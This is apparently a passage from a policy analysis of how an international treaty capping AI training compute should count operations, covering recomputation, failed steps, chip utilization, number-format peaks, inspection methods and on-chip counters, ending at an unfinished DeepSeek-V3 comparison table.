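Suppose the record shows 1.2 × 10^24 executed operations. If the run used full recomputation in every layer, the model required only 9 × 10^23 of them, and the run is legal. If it used no recomputation, the model required all 1.2 × 10^24, and the run exceeds the draft treaty's cap. A developer who falsely declared full recomputation could train with a third more operations than the treaty allows.

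A developer's records of running time might not show whether training used recomputation. In the *ScaleRLT* test, training took 36.2 seconds with three sequences at a time and no recomputation, and 36.3 seconds with sixteen at a time and recomputation. The chip was busy 96% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. The larger batches apparently used the chip efficiently enough to make up for the extra work. This was a small test in 32-bit arithmetic, so large runs may behave differently.

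Developers should therefore have to declare the recomputation setting. The documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend requesting includes utilization, training time and architecture, but not this setting. The declaration should specify

- which layers or steps the chips recalculated;
- the training stages and groups of chips to which the setting applied;
- when the setting changed, if it did.

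Counting operations separately for each group of chips matters in reinforcement learning, where some chips generate attempts and others train. Recomputation happens only in the backward pass, so the deduction for it should apply only to the training chips. At Reflection AI, these were about a sixth to a fifth of the total, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for every training chip. Taking a quarter off every chip's operations would remove far too much.

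A treaty could also limit the abuse by capping the deduction at one extra forward pass, or a quarter of the executed operations, and by requiring records for any deduction. Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that auditors can check. The same format would work here even if the legal total excluded recomputation, and it would give the inspector the executed total, the required total and an explanation of the difference.

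That difference would also matter to inspectors who monitor data centres from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a developer's declared workloads must add up to a total that inspectors estimate from sensors such as power meters. If the developer declared only the required operations, the recomputation would look like undeclared work.

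### Steps lost to hardware failures

Failures often interrupt large training runs, so the software regularly saves a copy of the model and its progress through the data. When a chip fails, the developer restarts from the latest copy, and the chips repeat every step since then. If failures happen at random times, each one forces the chips to repeat, on average, half the work done between copies. With a failure every three hours and a copy every ten minutes, the chips would repeat about 3% of their work.

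Reflection AI recorded 103 recoveries in the 21.9 days of its main run. It reports a "goodput" of 77%, meaning that 77% of the total time went into steps that the final model kept. The other 23%, about five days, was not all repeated work:

- For 1.7 days the company used the cluster for other purposes.
- At the median of 9.7 minutes each, the 103 restarts took about 0.7 days.
- The remaining 2.6 days or so covers lost training steps and any restarts that took longer than the median.

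If the chips spent all of those 2.6 days on training that was later lost, they performed about 16% more operations than the final model needed, though the true figure is probably lower. Repairs to the system raised goodput to 92.3% for the last fifth of the run, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures during Llama 3's training lowered its MFU by only about 1%.

Goodput also affects the hardware-based method. At peak throughput, Reflection AI's chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 21.9 days. Multiplying by the average MFU of 18% gives 4.7 × 10^24, but that average covers only the time the chips spent training. Multiplying by the goodput as well gives 3.6 × 10^24, about 9% above the 3.3 × 10^24 from the architecture-based formula.

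None of the existing rules mentions steps that are lost in a failure and have to be repeated. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, and the same reasoning fits lost steps. The European Commission's list of exclusions doesn't include lost steps, but its general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which lost steps don't. Lost steps would count under the principle that Casper and colleagues propose.

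It makes sense to leave steps repeated after a failure out of the legal total but require the developer to declare them, as with recomputation and the padding in mixture-of-experts models. The failure log and the saved copies of the model would show which steps the chips repeated. The token count in the architecture-based formula should include each repeated batch only once. If the developer deliberately trains on the same text several times, every pass still counts.

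The exclusion should cover only steps that the developer repeats with the same data and settings. When training becomes unstable, developers sometimes go back to an earlier copy and continue with different data or a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), having learned from the abandoned steps what to change. A developer could also run several versions from the same copy, keep the best and call the others failures to avoid counting them. Counting the abandoned steps whenever the data or settings change would prevent this, although it would be stricter than the Forum's rule on discarded branches.

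Reinforcement learning has a similar borderline case. Reflection AI lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch after a large fault. The European Commission counts the compute for generated data that a developer discards, because choosing the best samples requires generating all of them. Nobody chose between the lost attempts, so they resemble lost training steps more than rejected data. A treaty could exclude them if the developer can show from its log that the fault destroyed them before they were scored.

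## Peak throughput, utilization and chip-hours

Recomputation and hardware failures make chips do more arithmetic than the finished model needs. But chips also do far less than they could, because they spend much of every training run waiting. A treaty that counts from the hardware could use any of three quantities:

- the peak-based count, chip-hours × peak throughput, which is the most the chips could have done;
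- the achieved count, chip-hours × peak throughput × utilization;
- the measured count, which comes from counters built into the chips.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The architecture-based formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, or about 35% of that. Only the peak-based count exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53.

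The Frontier Model Forum's version of the hardware-based method is a peak-based count, while the European Commission and Erben and colleagues use achieved counts.

### Why chips run below their peak

Manufacturers calculate peak throughput as if every multiplier on the chip worked in every clock cycle, at the highest clock speed. The H100 has 132 processing blocks, each of which can do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, and its listed peak is based on 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three gives 989 trillion operations per second.

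Memory is one reason chips fall short of their peak throughput. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and Epoch AI notes that memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Steps that do little arithmetic with each number fetched leave the multipliers idle.

Communication is another. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many, which then have to exchange parameters and results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for two common ways of dividing the work:

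- If each chip stores a share of the parameters and sends it to the others when they need it, the overhead is about 10–15% on 64 chips.
- If the layers are split into four groups that work in sequence, chips are idle for about 15–25% of the time, because the later groups have to wait for the earlier ones.

The guide also warns that scattering a job across a 512-chip cluster at random can make it two to three times slower.

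Each training step of a small model contains so little arithmetic that fixed overhead, such as starting each calculation and synchronizing the chips, takes up a large share of the time. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports utilization of 12% to 51%, depending on model size, for a family of five Romanian-first language models, all trained on four H100s.

Power and heat also limit the clock speed. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an Nvidia study, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran an H100 continuously on large 16-bit matrix multiplications. Its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while the listed peak assumes 1,830 MHz. At that speed, the chip could have reached only about 74% of its listed peak on that task, even without any waiting.

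Some of the loss comes from mistakes. Nvidia was training a robot model on 256 H100s with a debugging option accidentally left on, and utilization rose 2.5-fold when the team removed it. If operations were counted at peak throughput, the faulty setup would have used 2.5 times as much of a developer's allowance for the same training.

### Utilization in recent runs

The table compares figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, with figures published in 2026. The percentages for Llama and Neurograf are calculated from their total operations and chip-hours.

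| Training | Chips | Utilization | Peak-based count ÷ achieved count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1, five models together | 4 H100s | 45% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 35% | 2.9 |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs, average | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% | 4.0 |
| Reflection AI's main run | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 5.6 |
| The nine largest of the Nvidia jobs | 5,888 H100s | 14% | 7.4 |

The JRC study's typical range of 20% to 60% therefore seems to start too high. Size alone doesn't explain the low figures for Nvidia's jobs, which ran in August and September 2025, since those on 1,024 chips averaged 35% and those on 1,536 chips averaged 12%. The jobs included many experiments that were probably untuned, so they may not be typical of a developer's most expensive run. But Reflection AI's full-scale run averaged only 18%. Its mixture-of-experts design may be part of the reason, since chips have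 to wait while tokens move between experts.

The gap widens if the chip-hours include interruptions. For Reflection AI's whole run, the peak-based count of 2.6 × 10^25 operations is about eight times what the model required. The count is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the training used only a third of the threshold. A treaty that counts chip-hours should specify whether they include restarts and time the cluster spent on other work.

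The figures also cast doubt on the European Commission's worked examples, which assume 50% utilization for two models. The Commission's 30% error margin covers that assumption only if true utilization was between 35% and 65%. Three of the five entries in the table are clearly below that range.

### Matching the peak to the utilization figure

The commonest error in an achieved count is to take a utilization figure measured against one format's peak and multiply it by another's. It is easy to make because developers follow two conventions:

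- *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measures every run against the 16-bit peak, including those in MXFP8.
- *ATTUNE* (2026), a study of tuning training software, uses the peak of the format in which each model was trained. It follows Nvidia's practice in doing so.

The Nvidia B200 has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 4,500 trillion in FP8. If a B200 sustains 900 trillion FLOP/s in an FP8 run, its utilization can correctly be reported as 40% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the FP8 peak. The table shows the speed an inspector would calculate from each percentage, in trillions of FLOP/s.

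| Declared utilization | Multiplied by 16-bit peak | Multiplied by FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, measured against the 16-bit peak | 900 (correct) | 1,800 |
| 20%, measured against the FP8 peak | 450 | 900 (correct) |

Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations, a twofold error could make a legal run of 8 × 10^23 appear to be 1.6 × 10^24, or an illegal run of 1.6 × 10^24 appear to be 8 × 10^23. The utilization percentage would not look suspicious in either case.

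The error can be larger with FP4, whose peak is four times the 16-bit peak on a GB200 and six times on a GB300. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures FP4 training against the 16-bit peak and notes that the resulting utilization can exceed 100%. An inspector would know that a figure of 110% needed explaining, but could accept 60% without noticing the problem.

A run that mixes formats needs a combined peak. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it from the number of operations in each format:

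effective peak = total operations / (operations₁ / peak₁ + operations₂ / peak₂ + …)

When a chip uses several number formats, its effective peak is the total number of operations divided by the time the chip would need to do them with each format running at full speed. If a GB200 did half its operations in FP4, 30% in FP8 and 20% in BF16, its effective peak would be about 5,300 trillion FLOP/s. A simple weighted average of the three peaks gives 7,000 trillion, which is a third too high.

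Pedersen and colleagues used this method for about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200s. The developers sometimes switched from a mix of formats to BF16 alone for debugging. The chips still performed roughly the same number of operations per second, but utilization rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. An inspector who multiplied this higher utilization by the mixed-format peak would have overcounted the operations.

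#### Two meanings of utilization

The term "GPU utilisation" in the Commission's formula can also be misread, because common monitoring tools use it for the share of time a chip is running any program. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU falls, because a chip waiting for memory still appears busy. If a developer entered 95% busy time for a run with an MFU of 35%, the formula would overstate the total by a factor of 2.7.

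Averaging chip counts and utilization separately can also give the wrong total. Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers report average chip numbers and utilization, because individual logs from 100,000 chips would be unwieldy. Suppose a developer used 1,000 chips at 50% utilization for one month and 9,000 chips at 20% for the next. The simple averages are 5,000 chips and 35%, which overstate the total by about half. The Commission's instruction to calculate each period separately avoids this error if developers also use a separate utilization figure for each period.

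#### Chips that do several jobs at once

A chip sometimes trains one model in FP16 while serving another in FP8. Erben and colleagues write that software can't currently separate the utilization of two programs on the same chip, so they advise regulators to assume the shortest format.

This can overestimate the total considerably. Suppose an H100's multipliers are busy 40% of the time, with half of that time spent on FP16 training and half on FP8 inference. Training runs at about 198 trillion FLOP/s, but the JRC advice gives 40% of the FP8 peak, or 791 trillion, which is four times as much. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is rare in frontier training, and a developer can avoid the overestimate by training on separate chips. The advice also works only if utilization means the share of time the multipliers are busy. If the developer measured utilization against the 16-bit peak, multiplying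 it by the FP8 peak produces the mismatch described above.

### Measuring operations on the chip

The counters that Pedersen and colleagues use are already present in Nvidia's chips and don't require any change to the training software. The method multiplies two readings:

1. the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores are working;
2. the clock speed as a share of its maximum.

If an H100's tensor cores work in half of all cycles and its clock runs at 80% of the maximum, the chip achieves 40% of its peak throughput. Multiplying that 40% by the peak throughput and the running time gives the number of operations. This method leaves out operations on the ordinary cores, but those are only about 0.2% of the arithmetic in a typical language-model layer.

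In tests on single matrix multiplications, the result was usually 1 to 2 percentage points too high. The chip processes matrices in fixed-size tiles and fills the gaps at the edges with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding added 2% to 3% on average and at most about 9%.

Agreement was weaker in real training. Across the 608 Nvidia jobs, average utilization was 25.0% according to the counters and 25.1% according to the developers' software, but the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. They agreed more closely on jobs with at least 768 chips, where the average gap was 2% to 12% of the reported utilization, depending on the size of the job. That is close enough to detect a large understatement, but not to determine whether a training run near the cap exceeded it.

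Some of the largest gaps came from errors in the developers' figures, though the developers were a chip company's own researchers and apparently had no reason to mislead anyone. One job on 288 chips reported 54% utilization, while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the model's experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first shortened them to 512. Correcting this lowered the reported figure to 18%. In another job, which trained a model that generates images and video, the software reported 26% and the counters showed 34%. An inspector relying on the lower figure would have counted about a quarter fewer operations than the counters indicated.

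A measured count still has limitations. The counters include recomputation and anything else the tensor cores do. They also record how busy the tensor cores are but not the number format, so a reading of 40% on an H100 could mean 396 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit or 791 trillion in FP8. Weighting operations by their bit width would largely avoid that problem on this chip, but counting them all equally can't. Pedersen and colleagues designed the method to find wasted capacity in Nvidia's own fleet, so a treaty would also need counter readings that the data centre's operator couldn't alter, and an equivalent for other manufacturers' chips.

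### The sixteen-chip limit

Utilization also affects the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues write that a training run of 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts, would take around a week on 16 H100s. Their more detailed note assumes FP8 at 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic", and gives 7.3 days. FP16 at 100% utilization would take the same time, because its peak throughput is half that of FP8.

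| Assumption for 16 H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 at 100%, or FP8 at 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP16 at 40% | 18 days | 5 years |
| FP16 at Neurograf's average of 45% | 16 days | 4.5 years |

The arithmetic in the draft is correct, and its assumption is suitably cautious for a safety limit. The last row is the most realistic for 16-bit training by a small group. The *Neurograf v1* project performed about 9.1 × 10^21 operations in 59 days on four H100s. At that rate, 16 H100s could pass the monitoring level in a little over two weeks. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 would take them years, although, as calculated earlier, newer chips with fast FP4 could reach it much sooner.

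### Which quantity to count

A peak-based count is the easiest to verify, because an inspector needs only the number and type of chips, the hours and a datasheet. It is also hard to understate, since a developer can't reduce it by claiming the chips were idle.

The main drawback of counting at peak throughput is that it penalizes inefficient developers. A cap of 10^24 operations counted at peak would allow about 281,000 H100-hours in 16-bit formats. In that time, a developer with 50% utilization could perform 5 × 10^23 operations, but one with 14%, the utilization of Nvidia's largest jobs, could perform only 1.4 × 10^23. Developers with slow networks or little engineering experience could perform the fewest. Raising the cap to 2.5 × 10^24 would let a developer at 40% utilization perform 10^24 operations, but one at 60% could then perform 1.5 × 10^24. The cap would also become looser as better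 training software raised utilization.

Even a peak-based count depends on which number format inspectors assume. If they couldn't tell which format Reflection AI had used and chose the GB300's FP4 peak to avoid undercounting, the count for its run would rise from 2.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly 50 times the number required to train the model.

An achieved count reflects the operations performed in training much more closely, but the developer supplies its most important input, the utilization rate. Suppose a run's peak-based count is 2.5 × 10^24. At its true utilization of 45%, the run performed 1.1 × 10^24 operations and broke the cap. If the developer declares 35%, the total is 8.8 × 10^23 and the run appears legal. Both percentages are ordinary, so an inspector couldn't reject either as implausible.

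Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate a cloud customer's compute from peak throughput, available time and an assumed average utilization. They describe the result as an upper bound, which it is only if the assumed utilization is at least as high as the real one. Assuming 75% would probably be high enough, because Epoch AI considers higher utilization very unlikely even on a single chip, and the clock-speed test on the H100 points to a similar limit.

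A peak-based count is probably best used as a first test. If chip-hours × peak throughput is below the cap, the run is legal whatever its utilization. If it is above, the treaty could presume 75% utilization and let the developer claim a lower rate only with supporting records. For example, a run with a peak-based count of 1.2 × 10^24 would come to 9 × 10^23 and need no further evidence. The peak should be that of the shortest format the chips support unless the developer can show which format it used. Developers would then have a reason to keep good records, because those who kept none would be assigned the highest plausible count.

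## Checking a declared count

A developer who claims a low utilization rate has to support it with records, and an inspector has to judge whether those records are believable. The inspector usually calculates total operations once from the model and once from the hardware, then asks the developer to explain any difference.

### Records to request

The annex by Erben and colleagues lists the documents that a developer should keep for a regulator:

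- the computing capacity allocated to each training phase, with the specifications of the cluster;
- utilization rates, both measured and predicted from smaller test runs;
- the developer's method of estimating compute, with its assumptions;
- the duration of training;
- the model's architecture, including its parameter counts and which parameters are active.

The list omits the number of training tokens, which the architecture-based method requires. Elsewhere, the study does call for token counts, passage lengths, utilization logs for the whole run and diagrams of how data moves between training phases. It also suggests that developers write out a formula for each phase and link it to the documents. A treaty should put all of this in one list and add the recomputation setting and a record of any number formats above 16 bits.

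The timing of the request matters too, because records that arrive after training are too late to prevent a violation of the cap. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main run, usually a few days to two weeks before it starts. By then the developer has finished its test runs and can state the number of chips, the amount of data, the expected utilization and the shortest and longest likely duration. An inspector can later compare this forecast with the final records, and a developer who forecast 60 days on 2,000 chips would have to explain why the run took 90.

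### Calculating both totals

With these records, an inspector can work through four steps:

1. Calculate the architecture-based total for each training phase, with corrections for frozen parameters and long passages, and add up the phases.
2. Calculate the hardware-based total for each phase from the non-sparse peak and the declared utilization, and add up the phases.
3. If the treaty excludes recomputation, subtract it from the hardware-based total.
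4. Divide the architecture-based total by chip-seconds × peak throughput. The result is the utilization that the chips must have achieved if the model's records are right.

The last step is needed because a declared MFU usually comes from the architecture and so isn't independent evidence. The implied utilization doesn't depend on the declared rate, so an inspector can compare it with other runs. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^23 operations and 1 million H100-hours in a 16-bit format. The chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the implied utilization is 22%, which is ordinary. Utilization of 4% would suggest that the chips also did other work or that the declared model or dataset is too small, while 85% would suggest that the developer left out some chip-hours.

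### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average (± 0.68), with an R² of 0.897.

The R² measures how well one set of estimates predicts the other, so it can be high even when the two sets disagree. If the hardware-based method always gave exactly double the architecture-based total, R² would be 1. R² also tends to be high when the models vary greatly in size. If the regression used logarithms and the totals typically varied by a factor of ten around their average, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical scatter of about a factor of two.

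The study doesn't explain what ± 0.68 measures. If it is a standard deviation, a twofold gap is less than one standard deviation above the average, so larger gaps should be fairly common. That would conflict with the twofold maximum that the study cites from earlier work. The sample also consists of developers who chose to publish their figures, and most probably had no reason to understate their totals.

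### Model H

One of the European Commission's examples appears to have a much larger gap. The Commission's total for Model H, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is calculated from 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilization of 50%. The annex gives no token count, but the model has only about 1 billion parameters. The short formula would give the same total only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex.

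Model H's size and chip-hours appear to match Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, though this is an inference because the Commission doesn't name the model. If the match is right, and if Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.23 billion parameters and trained on 9 trillion tokens (also unconfirmed), the short formula gives 6.6 × 10^22 operations. That is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model, which the Commission uses Model H to justify.

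There are at least three possible causes:

- **Utilization.** The assumed 50% may be too high. To explain the whole gap, utilization would have to be about 5%. Even at 12%, the lowest rate in the *Neurograf v1* family of small models, the hardware-based total would be 1.6 × 10^23, more than twice the result of the short formula.
- **Distillation.** Meta may have trained the model to match the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. The teacher then has to process the text too, at 2 operations per parameter per token. A teacher with 8 billion parameters would need 1.4 × 10^23 operations for 9 trillion tokens, twice as many as the small model's own training.
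- **Pruning.** Meta may have started with a larger model and removed some of its parameters. If the 370,000 hours include training before the removal, the final parameter count is too low for that part of the run.

Low utilization and distillation could together explain the gap. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the total would be 2.1 × 10^23 operations and the implied utilization 16%, close to the 18% of Reflection AI's main run. This explanation holds only if the 370,000 hours include the teacher's computation.

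The right total also depends on what the rules include. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's forward passes but not its training. For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's rule on existing weights seems to add the compute used to train a parent model that was then pruned. If that parent had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would add 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than either estimate for Model H. An inspector therefore needs the developer to say what each group of chips was doing, and can't resolve a gap like this by choosing the more plausible of two numbers.

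### Finding the cause of a gap

Some mistakes and omissions produce a recognizable ratio between the two totals.

| Hardware-based total ÷ architecture-based total | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| About 1.3 | The chips recomputed all activations |
| About 2 | The developer used the sparse peak, or an 8-bit peak with utilization measured against the 16-bit peak |
| About 0.5 | The developer used a 16-bit peak with utilization measured against the 8-bit peak |
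| About 2 to 5 | The developer entered the share of time the chips were busy instead of utilization |
| About 0.05 to 0.1 | The architecture-based total uses all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model |
| Below 1, no typical value | Some training ran on machines missing from the records |
| Above 1, no typical value | The chips also ran a teacher model, repeated lost steps or did undeclared training |

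These ratios only suggest where to look, since two causes can combine or cancel out.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Model H, whose estimates differ by a factor of about 9.9, would just pass. That threshold may be reasonable for accusing somebody of breaking the law, but it is far too loose for deciding whether a run is under a cap. A developer with an architecture-based total of 9 × 10^23 and a hardware-based total of 8 × 10^24 would pass, even though the hardware-based total is eight times the draft treaty's limit.

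A treaty could instead require the developer to explain the difference whenever the higher total exceeds the cap, and use the higher total until the developer does. If both totals are below the cap, an ordinary gap of 1.4 doesn't need to delay anybody.

Agreement between the totals doesn't prove that either is true. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the inputs to both totals. At least one input should therefore come from somebody else. Cloud companies, for example, already record chip-hours for billing, although these records help less when the developer owns the data centre.

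Another check is to compare the declared hours with energy use, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 370,000 H100-hours should take at most about 260 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A meter reading several times higher would suggest that the developer left out some of the hours.

Erben and colleagues also propose estimating a finished model's training compute from its test results. This could expose an extreme understatement, but it is a poor way to check a total near a cap, because better data and methods also improve test results.

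### The 30% margin

The European Commission's 30% margin is a percentage of the reported estimate, not of the true total. If a provider reports *R*, the true total can therefore be anywhere from 0.7 × *R* to 1.3 × *R*. Near the EU's threshold of 10^25, this has two effects:

- A provider who reports 7.7 × 10^24 may really have used 10^25.
- Only a report above 1.43 × 10^25 shows that the true total must be over the threshold.

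A reported count between those two figures doesn't settle which side of the threshold the model falls on, and the guidelines don't explain what happens then. A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith seems to have complied with the guidelines even if a later audit finds 1.02 × 10^25.

The 30% margin is also too narrow to cover the disagreement between the methods. If their results differ by a factor of two, no single reported figure is within 30% of both. The largest factor that one figure can cover is 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.86. A provider doesn't have to reconcile the results, because the Commission lets it choose one method.

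Under the AI Act, an understated total might let a provider avoid some evaluation and reporting duties. Under a cap, it would allow a prohibited run. With the same margin and a limit of 10^24 operations, a run at the limit could be reported as 7.7 × 10^23. The difference of 2.3 × 10^23 operations is about three times Model A's entire training run.

A treaty could keep an error margin but apply the cap to the top of the range:

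reported total × (1 + margin) ≤ cap

A developer with a 30% margin could then report at most 7.7 × 10^23 operations, while one whose records supported a 5% margin could report up to 9.5 × 10^23. Better measurement would therefore give a developer a larger usable allowance. The inspector would have to check the claimed margin as well as the total, so a treaty might allow only two or three standard margins, each with its own list of required records.

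### The harmonic mean

Erben and colleagues recommend calculating the total both ways and taking the harmonic mean as the final figure, which they describe as more robust. For two estimates *a* and *b*, it is

2 × *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The ordinary average exceeds the harmonic mean by (*a* − *b*)² / (2 × (*a* + *b*)). This is positive whenever the estimates differ, so the harmonic mean is then closer to the lower one. The table shows three pairs of estimates under a cap of 10^24.

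| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^23 | 1.12 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| 7 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.75 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^23 |

All three runs are legal if judged by the harmonic mean of their two estimates, including one that may have used five times the permitted compute. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, so if a developer can get one estimate down to half the cap, the run passes however high the other is. For Model H, using the unconfirmed Llama figures, the harmonic mean would be 1.2 × 10^23, compared with an ordinary average of 3.6 × 10^23.

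Averaging makes little sense here because it works for random errors, while a gap between these methods usually means that one input is wrong or that the methods counted different work. An ordinary average would lean less towards the lower estimate but would have the same problem. The recommendation also fits badly with the study's main text, where the hardware-based method is preferred for regulation because it is simple and protects trade secrets.

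### Estimating compute from outside

An automated check could reduce an inspector's reliance on the developer's records. Baker and colleagues describe three versions of their scheme for checking declared work against sensors outside the chips:

- The inspector measures chip-hours and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently.
- The inspector estimates executed operations from power readings and limits how many the developer may claim per required operation.
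- The inspector checks whether the power use and data traffic over time match the pattern expected from the declared work.

The chip-hours method is the easiest to put into practice, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the developer declares a 16-bit run of 8 × 10^23 operations. If the inspector assumes 50% utilization, they would expect the run to use about 449,000 chip-hours. If the developer achieved only 35%, the run used about 642,000, and 193,000 chip-hours spent on the declared run would look like undeclared work. At 50% utilization, those hours would be enough for another 3.4 × 10^23 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest giving developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. Assuming a lower rate would also reduce false alarms, but would make undeclared work easier to hide.

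A 2026 experiment tested whether software could estimate the number of operations in a training run without seeing the training code. It used two Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip, and recorded their power use, memory activity and the data traffic between them. The test covered 88 configurations of small language models, all trained in 16-bit formats. The researcher repeatedly calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 10.4% for the best version and 12.9% for a simpler version that used only the power readings. The error was larger when the researcher altered the training runs to mislead the estimator.

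Even in the cooperative case, half the estimates were off by more than 10.4%. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^23 therefore couldn't show that a run was under 10^24, though it could reveal that a developer had declared half the true total. The test also provides little evidence about clusters of thousands of chips or runs that mix number formats.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone constrain undeclared compute only weakly. Like other hardware records, the readings also include recomputation.

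### Counting on the chip

A more ambitious approach is to keep a running total in the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that would observe the chip's work and sign statements about it. Whenever the chip passed on a result, the processor would attach a "receipt" showing how many operations had gone into it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting values would give the training total. The processors could then certify that training took fewer than 10^24 operations without revealing the exact number or the model's architecture or data.

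Simply adding the totals would count some work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the same series, gives an example. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back marked "3,000". If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) avoids the error with a separate entry for each chip:

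1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, a new identity and a count of zero.
2. When it sends data, it attaches its whole list of chips and counts.
3. The receiving chip adds any chips missing from its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher count.

Chip A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, for a total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

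Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because it could contain the results of earlier training that the count would miss. The proposal is to log a digital fingerprint of all such data and either have an auditor confirm its source or make the developer wait, possibly for months, before using it.

The resulting total includes everything that could have influenced the model, which doesn't quite match any existing rule. It includes recomputation and padding, and could include unrelated work if a chip did other jobs between its restart and the training run. But it may leave out generated text that a chip discarded without sending on, which the European Commission counts.

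A fuller version would log each mathematical operation with the size and format of its inputs, and the second processor would repeat a random sample to check the log. An inspector could later apply almost any counting rule. This version would produce much more data, about 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips, or nearly 8 petabytes over 90 days.

None of this is ready to use. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches and aren't confident that all of them are practical. A working version for leading chips would take an estimated $10 million to $100 million of research, according to the technical report.

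### Matching the check to the counting rule

A treaty's counting rule is only as good as the inspector's means of checking it, and each check supports some rules better than others.

| Check | What it measures | Rules it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data records | Operations the model requires | Equal count without recomputation; bit-weighted count only with format records |
| Chip-hours from a cloud company or meter | Time in use | Peak-based count; achieved count only with a utilization rate |
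| Power-based estimate | Executed operations, roughly | A rough achieved count that includes recomputation |
| On-chip running total | Executed operations that could have influenced the model | Equal count with recomputation, if the chip can tell formats apart |
| Full on-chip log | Each operation, with its size and format | Equal, bit-weighted or higher-of-two count, with or without recomputation |

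For now, only the developer's records can support an equal count that leaves out recomputation. An on-chip running total could still help, because a chip executes at least as many operations as the model requires. If a complete and trustworthy total were below the cap, the run would be legal whether or not recomputation counted. The inspector would need to examine the detailed records only if the total were above the cap.

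## One training run under different counting rules

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good test case for these rules because the company published the model's size, training data, chip-hours and number formats. It is also one of the models that the MIRI draft uses to justify its cap.

### Checking the inputs

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for pre-training, the long initial run on general text:

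- 671 billion total parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion;
- 14.8 trillion tokens;
- 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market;
- FP8 for most matrix multiplications.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives layer sizes that can be used to check the number of active parameters. A token uses 187 million parameters for attention and 396 million for the rest of the layer in each of the 61 layers, which adds up to 35.6 billion. In most layers, the 396 million belong to eight of the 256 experts plus one shared expert, at 44 million each. The output projection and the routers bring the number of parameters that take part in multiplications to 36.6 billion, so DeepSeek's rounded 37 billion is about 1% too high.

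The chip-hours come to 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The calculations below assume that an H800 has the same peak throughput as an H100, since Nvidia mainly slowed the links between chips.

### Seven totals for one run

| Count | Calculation | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
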